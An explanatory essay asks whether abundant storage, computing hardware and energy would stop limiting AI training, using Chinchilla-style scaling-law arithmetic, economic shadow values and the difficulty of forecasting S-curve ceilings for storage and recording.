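# Whether storage, computing power and energy will stop limiting AI training

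## What the claim says, and what makes an input the limiting one

Training is the stage when a machine-learning model acquires its abilities. A computer runs the model on a large collection of examples, measures how badly it predicts them, and adjusts its internal numbers so that later predictions improve slightly. This takes recorded data to learn from, chips to do the arithmetic, and electricity to run the chips. Developers have improved their models largely by using more of each, so most forecasts of AI are about when one of them will run short.

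Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Its analysis *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* covers four factors that might stop training runs from growing: power supply, chip manufacturing capacity, data scarcity, and a "latency wall", meaning the delays that no large computation can avoid. Its *AI in 2030* also treats the availability of data and energy as potential obstacles.

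A contrary claim holds that the scarcity will end. It has three premises and a conclusion:

- Recorded data become plentiful relative to what training uses, because storage grows so large and cheap that little need go unrecorded.
- Computing hardware becomes plentiful relative to what training uses.
- Energy becomes plentiful relative to what training uses.
- Therefore something other than data, hardware or energy limits training.

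The premise about data depends on a further argument that storage grows along an S-shaped curve. No published work appears to state the whole argument. This version is a reconstruction with no known author, although parts of it are old.

The closest precedent for the claim comes from library science. In 1997 the computer scientist Michael Lesk, in *How Much Information Is There In the World?*, added up the world's books, films, photographs, broadcasts and telephone calls and estimated that they came to thousands of petabytes (a petabyte is 10^15 bytes). He compared this total with sales of disk and tape and concluded that soon after 2000 the world would produce more storage than people could fill. People could then keep everything, and no one would ever look at the typical record. Lesk expected the work of digital libraries to shift from scanning and compression to "selection, searching,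 and quality assessment".

Several recent writers reach a similar conclusion about AI for a different reason. *But won't we run out of data*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, argues that data, power and funding will probably not stop AI, because human beings learn from far less data than current models and run on about 100 watts. On this argument, a shortage would last only until somebody found more efficient methods. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that limits on data would slow a rapid rise in AI ability but not prevent it. In both arguments, the inputs can stay limited because training is expected to get by on less, whereas the abundance claim is that supply will outgrow need.

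Abundance cannot itself be a constraint. A developer with more chips than it can use gains nothing from another chip and loses nothing if one breaks. The conclusion that abundance "limits" training must therefore mean one of two things. It may mean that having a little more or less data, hardware or energy no longer makes a difference, and progress depends on something else, such as research ideas or time. Or it may mean that choosing what to use becomes the hard part, as Lesk expected for libraries. In that case, raw records are abundant but records worth training on are still scarce, so the premise that data is abundant holds only for raw records.

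On either reading, the conclusion follows easily from the premises. If a result could still improve, and no amount of data, hardware or energy would improve it, then something else must be limiting it. The claim therefore depends almost entirely on whether the premises are true, and they must all be true at the same time, because a surplus of recordings does little for a developer who lacks the chips to process them.

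### A training run in numbers

A language model reads text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and the training compute of a run is the total number of FLOPs it uses.

Training compute is about 6 × parameters × tokens, or C ≈ 6ND. In the forward pass, the computer makes a prediction by multiplying each parameter by a number and adding the product to a running sum, which takes two operations per parameter for each token. In the backward pass, it works back through the model to find how each parameter contributed to the error. According to *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026), the backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, or four more operations, which brings the total to six. Many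 newer models send each token through only some of their parameters. For these, *Hugging Carbon* (2026) counts only the active parameters as N.

The standard example is Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and described in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022). The rule gives 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion, or about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. Chinchilla is old and small by 2026 standards, but the same experiments produced the best-known formula relating inputs to results.

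That formula concerns the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. A model that had learned nothing and spread its guesses evenly over a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens would have a loss of about 10.4. A loss of 2 means the model gave the right token a probability of about 14 percent, on a geometric average.

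Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, with 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, and fitted a scaling law to their final losses:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because the next word in human text can't always be predicted. A/N^α is the penalty for having a model of finite size, and B/D^β is the penalty for training it on a finite amount of text. Each penalty shrinks as its own input grows and does not depend on the other input.

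In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the original data points from a published chart, refitted the same formula and got different constants. The original fitting program had stopped before it reached the best fit, as one of the 2022 paper's lead authors later confirmed, and rounding in the printed paper added to the error.

| | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
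|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.43 |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |
| Best number of tokens per parameter | about 70 | about 20 |

The re-estimate is the better guide because its ratio of 20 tokens per parameter agrees with how Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla and with the two other methods in their paper, while the ratio of 70 agrees with neither.

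### When one input grows alone

With the re-estimated constants, Chinchilla's loss comes to 1.974, the sum of a floor of 1.8172, 0.0815 from the model's finite size, and 0.0752 from the finite data. The table shows the loss the formula gives for a larger model alone, more data alone, or both.

| Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Parameter term | Data term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
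| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^23 | 0.0815 | 0.0752 | 1.974 |
| 700 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^24 | 0.0366 | 0.0752 | 1.929 |
| 7 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^25 | 0.0164 | 0.0752 | 1.909 |
| 70 billion | 14 trillion | 5.9 × 10^24 | 0.0815 | 0.0324 | 1.931 |
| 70 billion | 140 trillion | 5.9 × 10^25 | 0.0815 | 0.0139 | 1.913 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 5.9 × 10^25 | 0.0366 | 0.0324 | 1.886 |

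When only the number of parameters grows, the parameter term shrinks and the data term stays the same. The first tenfold increase lowers the loss by 0.045, and the next lowers it by only 0.020 though it takes ten times as much computing. Even an infinitely large model would have a loss of 1.892, because the data term stays at 0.0752 with 1.4 trillion tokens. When only the data grow, the data term shrinks in the same way and the loss approaches 1.899.

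The last row uses exactly as much computation as the two runs that enlarged a single input a hundredfold, but divides the increase evenly between model and data. It reaches 1.886, which is lower than the infinite model reaches on the original text.

These figures illustrate how the formula behaves and are not forecasts. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate a standard error of 0.03 for the floor alone, about a fifth of the distance between Chinchilla and that floor. The constants are also specific to one collection of text and one training method. On one large published set of training runs, *Skaling* (2026) tested an alternative formula that had about a third of the error when extrapolating to larger models.

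A more serious limitation affects the rows where only the model grows. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, point out that a bigger model is always at least slightly better in the formula, but real networks with far more parameters than examples begin to memorise those examples and predict new ones worse. With the term they add for this overfitting, a fixed body of data has a best model size, beyond which the achievable loss rises however much computation is used. The case against enlarging only one input is therefore somewhat stronger than the table suggests.

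### The value of one more unit

A binding constraint is the input on which a little extra spending would improve the result most, while more of the other inputs would do little. Economists measure this with an input's shadow value, which is how much one more unit would improve the result if the other inputs stayed the same. Strictly speaking, an input is abundant when its shadow value is zero.

The scaling law makes the shadow values easy to work out. Raising N by one percent shrinks the parameter term by α percent, so the gain is α × A/N^α × 1 percent. The gain from one percent more tokens is β × B/D^β × 1 percent. Since training compute is 6ND, either change requires one percent more compute, so the two gains can be compared directly. For Chinchilla, each is about 0.00028, so the run is balanced and shifting effort between model and data would not help. The binding constraint is the computing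 budget, and one percent more of it would lower the loss by about 0.00028 however the developer divided it. In the run with 7 trillion parameters and the original text, by contrast, one percent more data would lower the loss nearly five times as much as one percent more parameters.

Before Chinchilla, DeepMind had done a lopsided run of this sort when it trained Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. An earlier analysis by Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers with ten times the computing to make their models 5.5 times larger and their data only 1.8 times larger, and many had followed that pattern. For Gopher, the re-estimated law gives a parameter term of 0.050 and a data term of 0.132, and one percent more text would have helped almost three times as much as one percent more parameters. Chinchilla used the same computing budget with a quarter of the parameters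 and more than four times the text, and Hoffmann and colleagues report that it beat Gopher on a large range of tests.

Data therefore limited Gopher, though the world was not short of text. Hoffmann and colleagues note that even their 1.4 trillion tokens did not exhaust the corpus they had. Data became the bottleneck because the developer had allocated its budget badly. An input can limit one run without being scarce in general, so showing that it is scarce takes separate evidence.

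Which input limits training also depends on what the developer wants. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the rule of 20 tokens per parameter is best only for getting the lowest training loss from a fixed training budget. A company that expects its model to answer billions of questions will often train a smaller model on far more text than the rule advises, because a small model costs less each time somebody uses it. It therefore runs short of text sooner.

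### Inputs that replace one another and inputs that do not

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a study of AI systems that speed up AI research, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) write that whether an input becomes a bottleneck depends on how complementary the inputs are. Complements are useful only together, so a shortage of one limits progress more than it would if other inputs could substitute for it.

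Chips and electric power are close to perfect complements. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips but only enough power to run 60,000. Another 10,000 chips would add nothing to its output, while power for another 10,000 would raise output by a sixth. The smaller of the two quantities limits output, so the chips have a shadow value of zero. They are abundant in the strict sense, although each may have cost tens of thousands of dollars. In practice, the ratio of chips to power can vary somewhat, since an operator can buy more efficient chips or run the existing ones more slowly.

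Parameters and tokens can replace one another up to a point, but replacing one takes much more of the other as a model moves away from the balance between them. Under the re-estimated law, a developer who wants to match Chinchilla's loss with half the parameters needs about 3.6 trillion tokens, 2.6 times as many as Chinchilla used. With a quarter of the parameters, the developer needs about 29 trillion, or 21 times as many. Below roughly 11 billion parameters, no amount of text is enough to reach that loss.

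Theorists disagree about how far one input can substitute for another. In *Effective Frontiers*, Zou, Gong and colleagues (2026) describe learning as gradually covering patterns, from common to rare. They treat the avoidable part of the loss as roughly the largest of three shortfalls, in model size, data and the amount of optimisation, whereas the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues adds its terms. If only the largest shortfall counts, reducing another brings no benefit, but if the terms add, it brings a small one. The practical difference is modest, because the sum of two positive terms is never more than twice the larger, and under both accounts a developer should reduce the largest term first.

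Developers can also substitute one input for another by changing what they spend money on. Bryant and Liu describe a choice between buying new data and using computation for another pass over existing data. When data are free, their best plan is the Chinchilla plan. As data get more expensive, it shifts towards a smaller dataset and more passes.

When inputs are complements, making one more plentiful moves the bottleneck to another. An interactive model hosted by Stanford lets users set growth rates for chips, energy and memory bandwidth, the speed at which data move in and out of a chip's memory. If chip production grows by 80 percent a year or more, energy becomes the constraint. If energy then grows by 50 percent a year, memory bandwidth becomes the constraint. The model is a simplified teaching tool and can't establish actual quantities, but it shows why even very good evidence that one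 input has become plentiful doesn't tell us whether training as a whole is any less constrained.

### Three regimes of training

Researchers now often assume that one of the claim's premises is true and study what follows. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) examines the lowest loss achievable with a fixed number of distinct tokens and unlimited computation. Kim, Kotha and colleagues study the same problem in *Pre-training Under Infinite Compute* because computing grows much faster than the supply of web text. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026), Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues also start from the observation that training compute is outpacing high-quality data.

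This work gives the abundance claim mixed support. It presents as a serious possibility that computation will stop being the bottleneck, but because good data are running short relative to it. Computing power can grow faster than the supply of data without being plentiful.

In July 2026 Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, put the two situations into a single formula. Besides its D fresh tokens, a developer can train on D′ derived tokens, which it makes from the fresh ones by repeating them or by having another model paraphrase them. The law becomes

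L = E + A/N^α + B/(D + ηD′)^β

where η, a number between 0 and 1, is the worth of a derived token compared with a fresh one. In their experiments η falls as derived tokens pile up, so that the total benefit levels off at a ceiling. For a model of a given size, this divides training into three regimes:

- **Compute-bound.** More derived tokens would still lower the loss. The developer has text left to exploit and lacks the computation to exploit it.
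- **Data-bound.** The derived tokens have given all they can. Only fresh text lowers the loss further.
- **Model-bound.** Neither more computation on this model nor more text would help, and the loss sits at E + A/N^α. Only a larger model does better.

With the constants above, the model-bound floor for a model of Chinchilla's size is 1.899, the value the loss approached when only the data grew.

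Qin and colleagues trained models of 14 million to 600 million parameters, so applying their results to models of commercial size is extrapolation. Within the range they tested, the compute-bound region narrows as models get larger and as the amount of fresh text per parameter increases. A large model with plenty of text gains little from training on it again.

Suppose hardware and energy become abundant but usable text does not. A developer would no longer be compute-bound, because it could make all the derived tokens it wanted. It would not be model-bound either, since a larger model takes only more chips and power, so it would end up data-bound. Model size is therefore not an independent limit for a developer with unlimited hardware, and abundant hardware makes data more likely to be the limiting input.

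Suppose all three premises hold and the plentiful data is the kind that training can use. The parameter and data terms both go to zero, and the loss falls to E. Further improvement then has to come from something the formula holds fixed, such as the kind of data, the training task, or the training method. This is the most exact meaning available for "something else then limits training". It also shows how strong the claim is, because E is a property of a particular body of text. Qin and colleagues, using a different corpus and much smaller models, estimate E at 1.35, with a 95 percent interval from 1.0 to 1.6, while Besiroglu and colleagues estimate it at 1.82.

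### Three senses of plenty

People call an input plentiful when there is a lot of it, when it is cheap, or when there is more of it than anyone needs. The abundance claim requires that there be more than anyone needs, but the evidence for it usually concerns quantity or price.

A large physical stock, such as the bytes on the world's disks or the watt-hours its power stations generate, is the easiest to document. But most of it can be out of reach. Time magazine cites estimates that search engines cannot access between 96 and 99.8 percent of online data, which sit behind paywalls and passwords or in private storage. A large stock can also be small compared with the flow that might fill it. IEEE Spectrum's *Racing Toward Yottabyte Information* put the data created in 2016 at more than 16 zettabytes (a zettabyte is 10^21 bytes), expected about ten times as much by 2025, and observed that only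 a fraction of this could ever be stored.

A low price per gigabyte makes one more gigabyte affordable, but whether storage is abundant depends on how many gigabytes a use requires. *Don't write for LLMs, just record everything* recommends that people log their keystrokes, screenshots and conversations for their AI assistants, and it calls storage "relatively abundant". It makes an exception for continuous video of every screen, which might be expensive to keep searchable. The price per gigabyte is the same in both cases, but video requires many more gigabytes.

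The definition of abundance describes a stock that is large relative to need. Lesk gave the example of a fast author, who might write a megabyte a year. Lesk expected everybody to have at least a gigabyte of personal storage by 2000, enough for a thousand years of that author's writing. A second gigabyte would have been worthless to the author if there was only writing to store.

An input can be abundant and still expensive, like the surplus chips in the data centre without enough power. It can also become cheaper and remain scarce. Computation has become much cheaper per operation, yet developers still compete for it. A shadow value of exactly zero is too strict a standard for real purchases, since almost everything costs something. A workable test is whether doubling the price would change how anybody trains a model.

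### Why a cheap input can stay scarce

The author in Lesk's example needed a gigabyte at most because the author produced only text. Once storage is cheap enough, people find other things to put in it. This extra use of a resource because it has become cheaper is called induced demand. *Stages of data gathering for AI training*, a personal essay of 2026, imagines wearable devices that capture everything their owners see and hear. At 60 gigabytes per person per day, a billion users would produce 22 zettabytes a year. The essay concludes that the winners may be the companies with the best "forgetting algorithms", which keep only what matters. Nobody has built such a system on that scale, and the figure is one writer's calculation. Still, the example shows how storage that was ample for one use can be far too small for the next.

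A buyer keeps adding units of an input as long as one more is worth more than its price. When the price falls, more uses become worth paying for, so the buyer adds units until one more is again worth about what it costs. How much use grows depends on how strongly demand responds to price. When the price halves, spending falls if use rises by only a quarter, and some capacity may stand idle. If use triples instead, spending rises by half, and the input can be as hard to get as before.

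Demand for training compute seems to respond strongly to falling prices. In the worked example, a hundredfold increase in compute, divided well between model size and data, lowered the loss from 1.974 to 1.886. Under the formula, further increases keep helping as long as the supply of fresh data also grows, so a developer who could afford ten times as many operations would have a use for them. Demand for storing a fixed collection of text responds differently, because once the collection and its backups are on disk, cheaper disks give the developer no reason to store it again. Induced demand is therefore a reason to doubt the hardware and energy premises in particular. It affects the data premise only where cheap storage leads people to record new kinds of things.

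An input can get cheaper for decades and still limit training, so buyers' behaviour is better evidence of whether it does. Waiting lists, rationing and rising prices indicate that people want more of an input than they can get on the old terms, so one more unit is still worth something to them. By that test, the industry has no surplus of hardware or energy. The *Technology Report* from the consulting firm Bain lists shortages of power, construction services, chips such as graphics processors, and equipment such as switchgear and cooling, which make it difficult to build data centres fast enough to meet demand. Electricity is perhaps the hardest of these to expand, according to the report.

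These signs are imperfect. A price can rise because production has become more expensive, even if demand has not changed. A shortage may last only until a factory or power line is finished, so it shows that an input is limiting now but is weak evidence about whether it will be in ten years. The abundance claim is about the future, so present shortages count against it mainly where supply has been expanding quickly and demand has kept pace.

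For data, licence prices are the most informative. The essay on data gathering reports that Google pays about $60 million a year for the right to train on posts from the discussion site Reddit. Storing those posts costs a tiny fraction of that.

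## The S-curve argument that storage will saturate

The premise that recorded data become plentiful rests on a separate argument about disks and tapes:

1. There is a ceiling on what people and machines could usefully record.
2. Storage capacity keeps growing.
3. Capacity therefore passes the ceiling at some point, and after that nobody has to throw away a useful recording for lack of room.
4. From then on, storage does not limit what developers can keep for training.

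This conclusion is only about disk space, and whether the recordings would improve a model is a separate question. Recording follows an S-curve because there is a limit to how much anyone could want to record. It grows fast at first, slows as it nears that limit, and then flattens.

Lesk worked out such a ceiling for text on the web. About 50 million people used the internet in 1997. He thought this might grow twentyfold, to a billion, and that each user might put up to 20 times as much of their life online. Together, these increases would bring the text on the web to about 800 terabytes. He also estimated a ceiling for one person. An American who watched television and read at the average rate for seventy years would take in around six gigabytes of words, and shops already sold 23-gigabyte drives.

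Trotman and Zhang (2013) added dates to this argument in *Future Web Growth and its Consequences for Web Search Architectures*. World population and the share of people online will both level off, so they expected the growth of human writing on the web to stabilise while disks kept improving. They predicted that a single drive would hold the index of the whole web within about ten years, all its searchable text within twenty, and its images too within thirty. They counted only what people put on the public web and left out raw data from machines.

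The computer scientist Jimmy Lin (2015) gave a more everyday example in a magazine column. When digital music was new, he had to delete files to make room for his collection, which took up most of his hard drive. Later the whole collection fitted on his phone. Disks had improved many times over, but the need for music storage had levelled off. He could still listen for at most 24 hours a day, and beyond a certain point he could not hear any improvement from larger files.

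### Two ceilings with opposite effects

"Saturation" can refer to the demand for storage or to the technology. Space becomes plentiful if demand levels off while disks keep improving, but runs short if disks stop improving while people record more and more. Both curves have the same shape, so showing that storage follows an S-curve doesn't show that space will become plentiful. For that, demand must flatten before capacity does, or at least at a lower level.

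Growth in disk capacity can slow suddenly, as Brian Hayes, who writes about computing and mathematics, found. Between 1997 and 2002 the capacity of disk drives doubled every year, and he replaced a 3-gigabyte drive with a 120-gigabyte one. He noted at the time that the same trend would produce a 120-terabyte drive by about 2012. By 2016, when he returned to the subject in *Where's My Petabyte Disk Drive?*, four more doublings should have brought drives to about a petabyte, but the largest on sale held 10 terabytes. Disks stored about a thousandth as many bits per square inch as the old trend implied.

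Hayes concluded that the years of rapid growth in storage density were the exception. In the 1990s engineers had introduced more sensitive read heads and then packed magnetic regions more tightly by turning them upright, and he knew of no comparable advance since. Over fifty years, density had risen from about 10^5 to 10^12 bits per square inch, a tenfold increase every seven years. At that rate a petabyte drive was about 15 years away, though he considered this estimate very uncertain.

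Storage capacity did keep growing, so the premise that it keeps growing still holds. But the estimated date at which it passes any given ceiling moved by more than a decade because one forecaster, who knew the field well, had measured the trend over five unusual years.

### The logistic equation

The usual S-curve is the logistic curve. A quantity y follows it when

y′ = k · y · (1 − y/L)

where y′ is the speed at which y increases.

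The **growth rate**, k, is the proportional rate of growth while the quantity is still small. If k is 0.18 a year, the quantity at first grows by about 20 percent a year and doubles in a little under four years.

The **ceiling**, L, is the level that the curve approaches and never passes. The growth rate is multiplied by 1 − y/L, which shrinks as y nears the ceiling. This factor is 0.99 when y is one percent of the ceiling, so growth is almost exponential. By 90 percent it has fallen to 0.1, and growth is a tenth of what it would be without a ceiling.

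The **inflection point** is where the curve is steepest. Each year adds more than the last until that point, and less afterward. A logistic curve reaches it at half the ceiling.

For a quantity that starts at y₀, the equation has the solution

y(t) = L / (1 + (L/y₀ − 1) · e^(−kt))

Two curves both start at 1 and have a growth rate of 0.18 a year, but one has a ceiling of 100 and the other a ceiling of 1,000. The last column shows plain exponential growth at the same rate.

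| Year | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 1,000 | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 5.8 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 20 | 27 | 35 | 37 |
| 30 | 69 | 181 | 221 |
| 40 | 93 | 573 | 1,339 |

After ten years the two S-curves are less than five percent apart, although one ceiling is ten times the other. The gap can be even smaller if the forecaster also has to estimate the growth rate. With a rate of 0.185 instead of 0.18, the curve with the low ceiling stays within about one percent of the other for the whole ten years. By year thirty, the low curve has reached 72 and the high one 181. Few statistics on the world's data are accurate to one percent, so a forecaster in year ten who had only these measurements could not tell which curve to expect.

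The timing of the slowdown is less sensitive than the level. The curve with a ceiling of 100 reaches its inflection point after 25.5 years and the curve with a ceiling of 1,000 after 38.4, so a tenfold higher ceiling postpones the slowdown by about 13 years. Similar arithmetic helps the storage argument. If capacity grows at 0.18 a year, it grows tenfold in about 13 years, so underestimating the ceiling on recording by a factor of ten makes the predicted date of plentiful storage about 13 years too early. The argument can therefore hold even if the estimate of the ceiling is very bad, but it fails if there is no ceiling or if capacity stops growing too soon.

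### How well a fit can find the ceiling

Statisticians and forecasters have studied this problem in several fields. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) traces it to the brake in the equation. While y is small, the brake has almost no effect, so early data provide a lot of information about the growth rate but very little about the ceiling. Late data provide little information about the growth rate.

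Three perfect measurements are enough to calculate all three parameters of an exactly logistic process, but real processes need not be logistic. Sandberg and colleagues describe an S-curve that is purely exponential until the quantity reaches half its ceiling. Before that point, even an infinite number of perfect measurements would not be enough to calculate the ceiling. Similarly, if the first people to adopt a technology behave differently from everyone else, data on them cannot be used to predict when the rest will stop adopting it.

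In one simulation, the true ceiling was 1, and a program estimated it from five slightly noisy points before the inflection. Over 500 repetitions, the average estimate was 0.88 when the growth rate was unknown and 1.04 when it was known, but individual estimates varied much more. The test was also generous, because the estimation assumed from the start that the ceiling lay between 0 and 2.

Fitted logistic curves tend to underestimate the ceiling. They usually put the inflection point close to the present, and since a logistic curve inflects at half its ceiling, they also put the ceiling at about twice the current level. Sandberg and colleagues advise treating an estimate made before the inflection as a lower bound. They cite peak oil, where forecasters have repeatedly predicted an imminent worldwide decline since the 1950s while production kept rising. A logistic forecast published in July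 2020 put the eventual total of COVID-19 infections at 14.12 million, but by September 2021 the count was at least ten times that.

Theodore Modis, a physicist who has fitted logistic curves for decades, is more optimistic about the method but reports the same bias. In *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (2007), he warns that every fitting program flattens the curve as early and as low as its settings allow. To compensate, he fits the data several times with different weights and keeps the highest ceiling. His forecast for the number of American Nobel laureates still proved 18 percent too low ten years later.

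Modis and Alain Debecker measured the uncertainty by simulating tens of thousands of curves with random noise and fitting them. When the data cover about half the curve and each point has an error of about 10 percent, the ceiling is uncertain by 20 percent in either direction, at 95 percent confidence. The uncertainty falls sharply when the data cover more of the curve. *Forecasting Energy Needs with Logistics* (2024) applies this approach to crude oil that American producers extracted by the traditional method. The data there cover 85 percent of the curve, and the paper gives the ceiling to within 2.8 percent. By contrast, *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) reports relatively poor joint estimates of growth rate and ceiling from data that stop around the middle of the curve.

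Modis's error margins are correct only if the process is logistic, and they give the precision of a fit only once the forecaster knows roughly how much of the curve has passed. Nobody knows that for storage. *Forecasting* (2020), a long review of the field, treats how early the final ceiling can be determined as the crucial question, and it describes the Debecker and Modis simulations as the only study to quantify the answer. The low bias also affects fits to both demand and technology, so a forecaster can predict either plenty or shortage by choosing which curve to fit. Plenty seems likely if demand is about to flatten, and shortage seems likely if technology is.

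### A similar curve with the opposite conclusion

In February 2025 a group of Chinese researchers used logistic curves to argue that data and computing will become scarcer. Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, model the history of AI as a sum of several logistic curves, one for each wave of technology:

y(t) = a₀ + Σ aᵢ / (1 + e^(−(t − mᵢ)/wᵢ))

Here a₀ is the starting level, aᵢ is the height that wave i adds, mᵢ is the year of its midpoint, and wᵢ sets how long the wave takes, so 1/wᵢ corresponds to the growth rate. They fitted this to a count of well-known AI systems from 1950 to 2023 and found three waves, with midpoints in 1957, 1993 and 2024. They expect the current wave to level off between 2035 and 2040 unless there is a theoretical breakthrough.

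Jin and colleagues then fitted a single logistic curve to each of two inputs. They used the number of internet users from 1992 to 2020 to represent the supply of data, and the average number of transistors in new graphics processors from 1982 to 2022 to represent computing power. Both curves approach saturation after 2035. They conclude that the bottlenecks in data and computation will become increasingly apparent, and that future AI will have to depend less on data.

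Their main result shows both signs of the bias that Sandberg and colleagues describe. The fitted midpoint falls in 2024, just after the data end in 2023, and the predicted number of systems in 2040 is about twice the number in 2023. A fit would often look much the same if the data held no information about the ceiling, though this doesn't prove the forecast wrong. Their model also fits past data better than an exponential does, but this is weak evidence because their model has many more adjustable parameters.

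The curve for internet users is more trustworthy than the curve for transistors per chip. The number of users can't exceed the number of people, so its ceiling doesn't have to be inferred from the data. No such limit applies to transistors per chip, and the world's total computing power also depends on how many chips factories make.

Trotman and Zhang had used the same levelling-off of internet users to predict that storage would become plentiful. The two conclusions are compatible, because if people stop writing more each year, disks catch up with the text and developers who train on text have less new material. The same is true of anything else people produce by hand. This is a problem for the abundance claim, which also needs data to be plentiful.

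### Forecasters who called the end too early

It is safe to predict that growth will level off if you don't say when. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a May 2026 post by Scott Alexander on the blog Astral Codex Ten, collects cases in which forecasters did say when and were wrong. The United Nations repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates were about to stabilise, but they kept falling. Each year, official forecasters predicted that solar installations would level off, but installations kept growing at the same pace.

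Alexander's main example is a paper on AI time horizons. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes half the time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) gives a figure of four minutes for GPT-4, which was released in 2023. METR had found that time horizons were growing exponentially, doubling every seven months. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's figures for 15 leading models and found that the inflection point had already passed, on 6 June 2025. Alexander reports that the next model released departed from the curve.

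Ge and colleagues were more careful than the paper's place in his list suggests. They wrote that continued exponential growth was plausible and that they wanted to show how fragile the existing forecasts were, not to make a rigorous one. But their fit still illustrates the problem. The newest model in their data dated from November 2025, so the inflection once again landed just before the data ended. METR's researchers had also tried an S-curve and put the inflection far in the future.

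The difference is probably due in part to the two fits minimising different errors. METR fitted the logarithm of the time horizon, which gives every doubling equal weight. Ge and colleagues fitted the time horizon itself, so the few most recent models, which had by far the longest horizons, largely determined the curve. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the errors of the two methods are not comparable.

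They also offered a reason to expect a plateau. In their second model, ability is the product of two S-curves, one for the base model and one for its training in step-by-step reasoning. They proved that if the inflection points of such curves are spread out in time, their product grows roughly exponentially, though at a slowing rate, until the last inflection point, and then flattens. The trend therefore lasts as long as new technologies keep arriving, and past data can't show whether another one will.

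Alexander accepts that every exponential trend ends, and gives the airspeed record as an example. Propellers and jets each improved until they reached their limits, and the record has stood at about 3,500 kilometres an hour since the last technology reached its limit. He thinks the best way to predict when a trend will end is to understand what drives it. Someone who doesn't understand that, he argues, should assume the trend will continue for about as long as it has already lasted, a rule of thumb called Lindy's Law. AI had been scaling up for about seven years, so he put the chance of it stopping within two more at 22 percent. This matches a version of the rule in which a trend that has lasted T years has a T/(T + s) chance of lasting at least s more. The chance of AI scaling lasting at least two more years is then 7/9, or about 78 percent, which leaves a 22 percent chance of it stopping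 sooner.

The rule gives sensible results for disks if the forecaster picks the right trend. Hayes's annual doubling was five years old in 2002, so under the rule its chance of lasting ten more years was 5/15, or one in three. The slower trend since the 1950s was far older, so it deserved far more confidence. But the rule doesn't determine which trend to use, and that choice made a thousandfold difference.

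The reply to Alexander is that modellers often leave out the end of growth. The post *all exponentials are eventually s curves* complains that they seem not even to consider that growth will stop. A commenter objected that predicting an end without a date is useless for planning, since growth could stop tomorrow or long after it would affect any plans. Another answered that a curve that bends at least has the right shape, and someone replied that the shape is still wrong where it matters if the bend is in the wrong place.

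Both sides have a point, but neither settles the question about storage. Every physical trend ends, including growth in recording and growth in disk storage, so the argument depends on which ends first. Following Alexander's own advice means looking at what drives the demand for storage.

### Whether recording has a ceiling at all

Lin writes the upper bound on data from human activity as the total amount of activity multiplied by the data density, which is the amount of data each unit of activity generates. The amount of activity has a ceiling. A day has 24 hours, and the population forecasts he cites range from a peak of about 9.4 billion in the 2070s to as many as 12.3 billion in 2100. Even the highest forecast is less than double the population when he wrote.

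Data density has a ceiling only in special cases. The saturation argument works for text, because a page takes the same few kilobytes however good the equipment becomes. A film has no natural size, because cameras can always record more detail. Lin points out that detail too fine for the eye to see may still be useful, since somebody may want to zoom in later. He also imagines scanners that monitor a person's body continuously. When density can grow exponentially, a fixed number of people does little to limit the total amount of data, and storage becomes plentiful only if capacity grows faster than resolution. Lin doubts that either will grow much faster than the other, because better disks and better sensors come largely from the same progress in electronics.

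One of Hayes's readers wrote that an ordinary high-definition film took up to a gigabyte per half hour, and expected a three-dimensional film at much higher resolution and frame rate to take 50 to 100 gigabytes for the same length. That is roughly a hundredfold increase. At Hayes's long-run rate of tenfold every seven years, disk capacity would take 14 years to grow that much.

The history of recording looks more like a series of S-curves than a single one. Text filled its niche, then music did, and each new medium started on a much larger scale than the one before. Modis describes the same pattern in products and technologies, where a new curve starts as the old one nears its end. He also says forecasters should fit an S-curve only to something that multiplies in a limited niche. Listening time is such a niche for music. It is hard to name one for recordings in general, so it is hard to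 say what their ceiling would be.

Hayes gives the best reason to expect demand for storage to saturate. He argues that people won't keep buying more storage just because it gets cheaper. Once they have room for everything they might want to keep, a thousand times more space is hardly more useful. In 2002 he doubted that his files would ever fill a terabyte. By 2016 he had a terabyte drive that held a lifetime of words, pictures, music and video, and it was half full. He adds that a petabyte would hold about a billion books or a million hours of film, which is more than anyone could read or watch.

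Sharing lowers demand for storage further, so the total amount stored can fall even as people watch more. If a million people each keep a copy of a 3-gigabyte film, they use 3 petabytes. If a streaming service keeps a thousand copies for all of them, it uses 3 terabytes.

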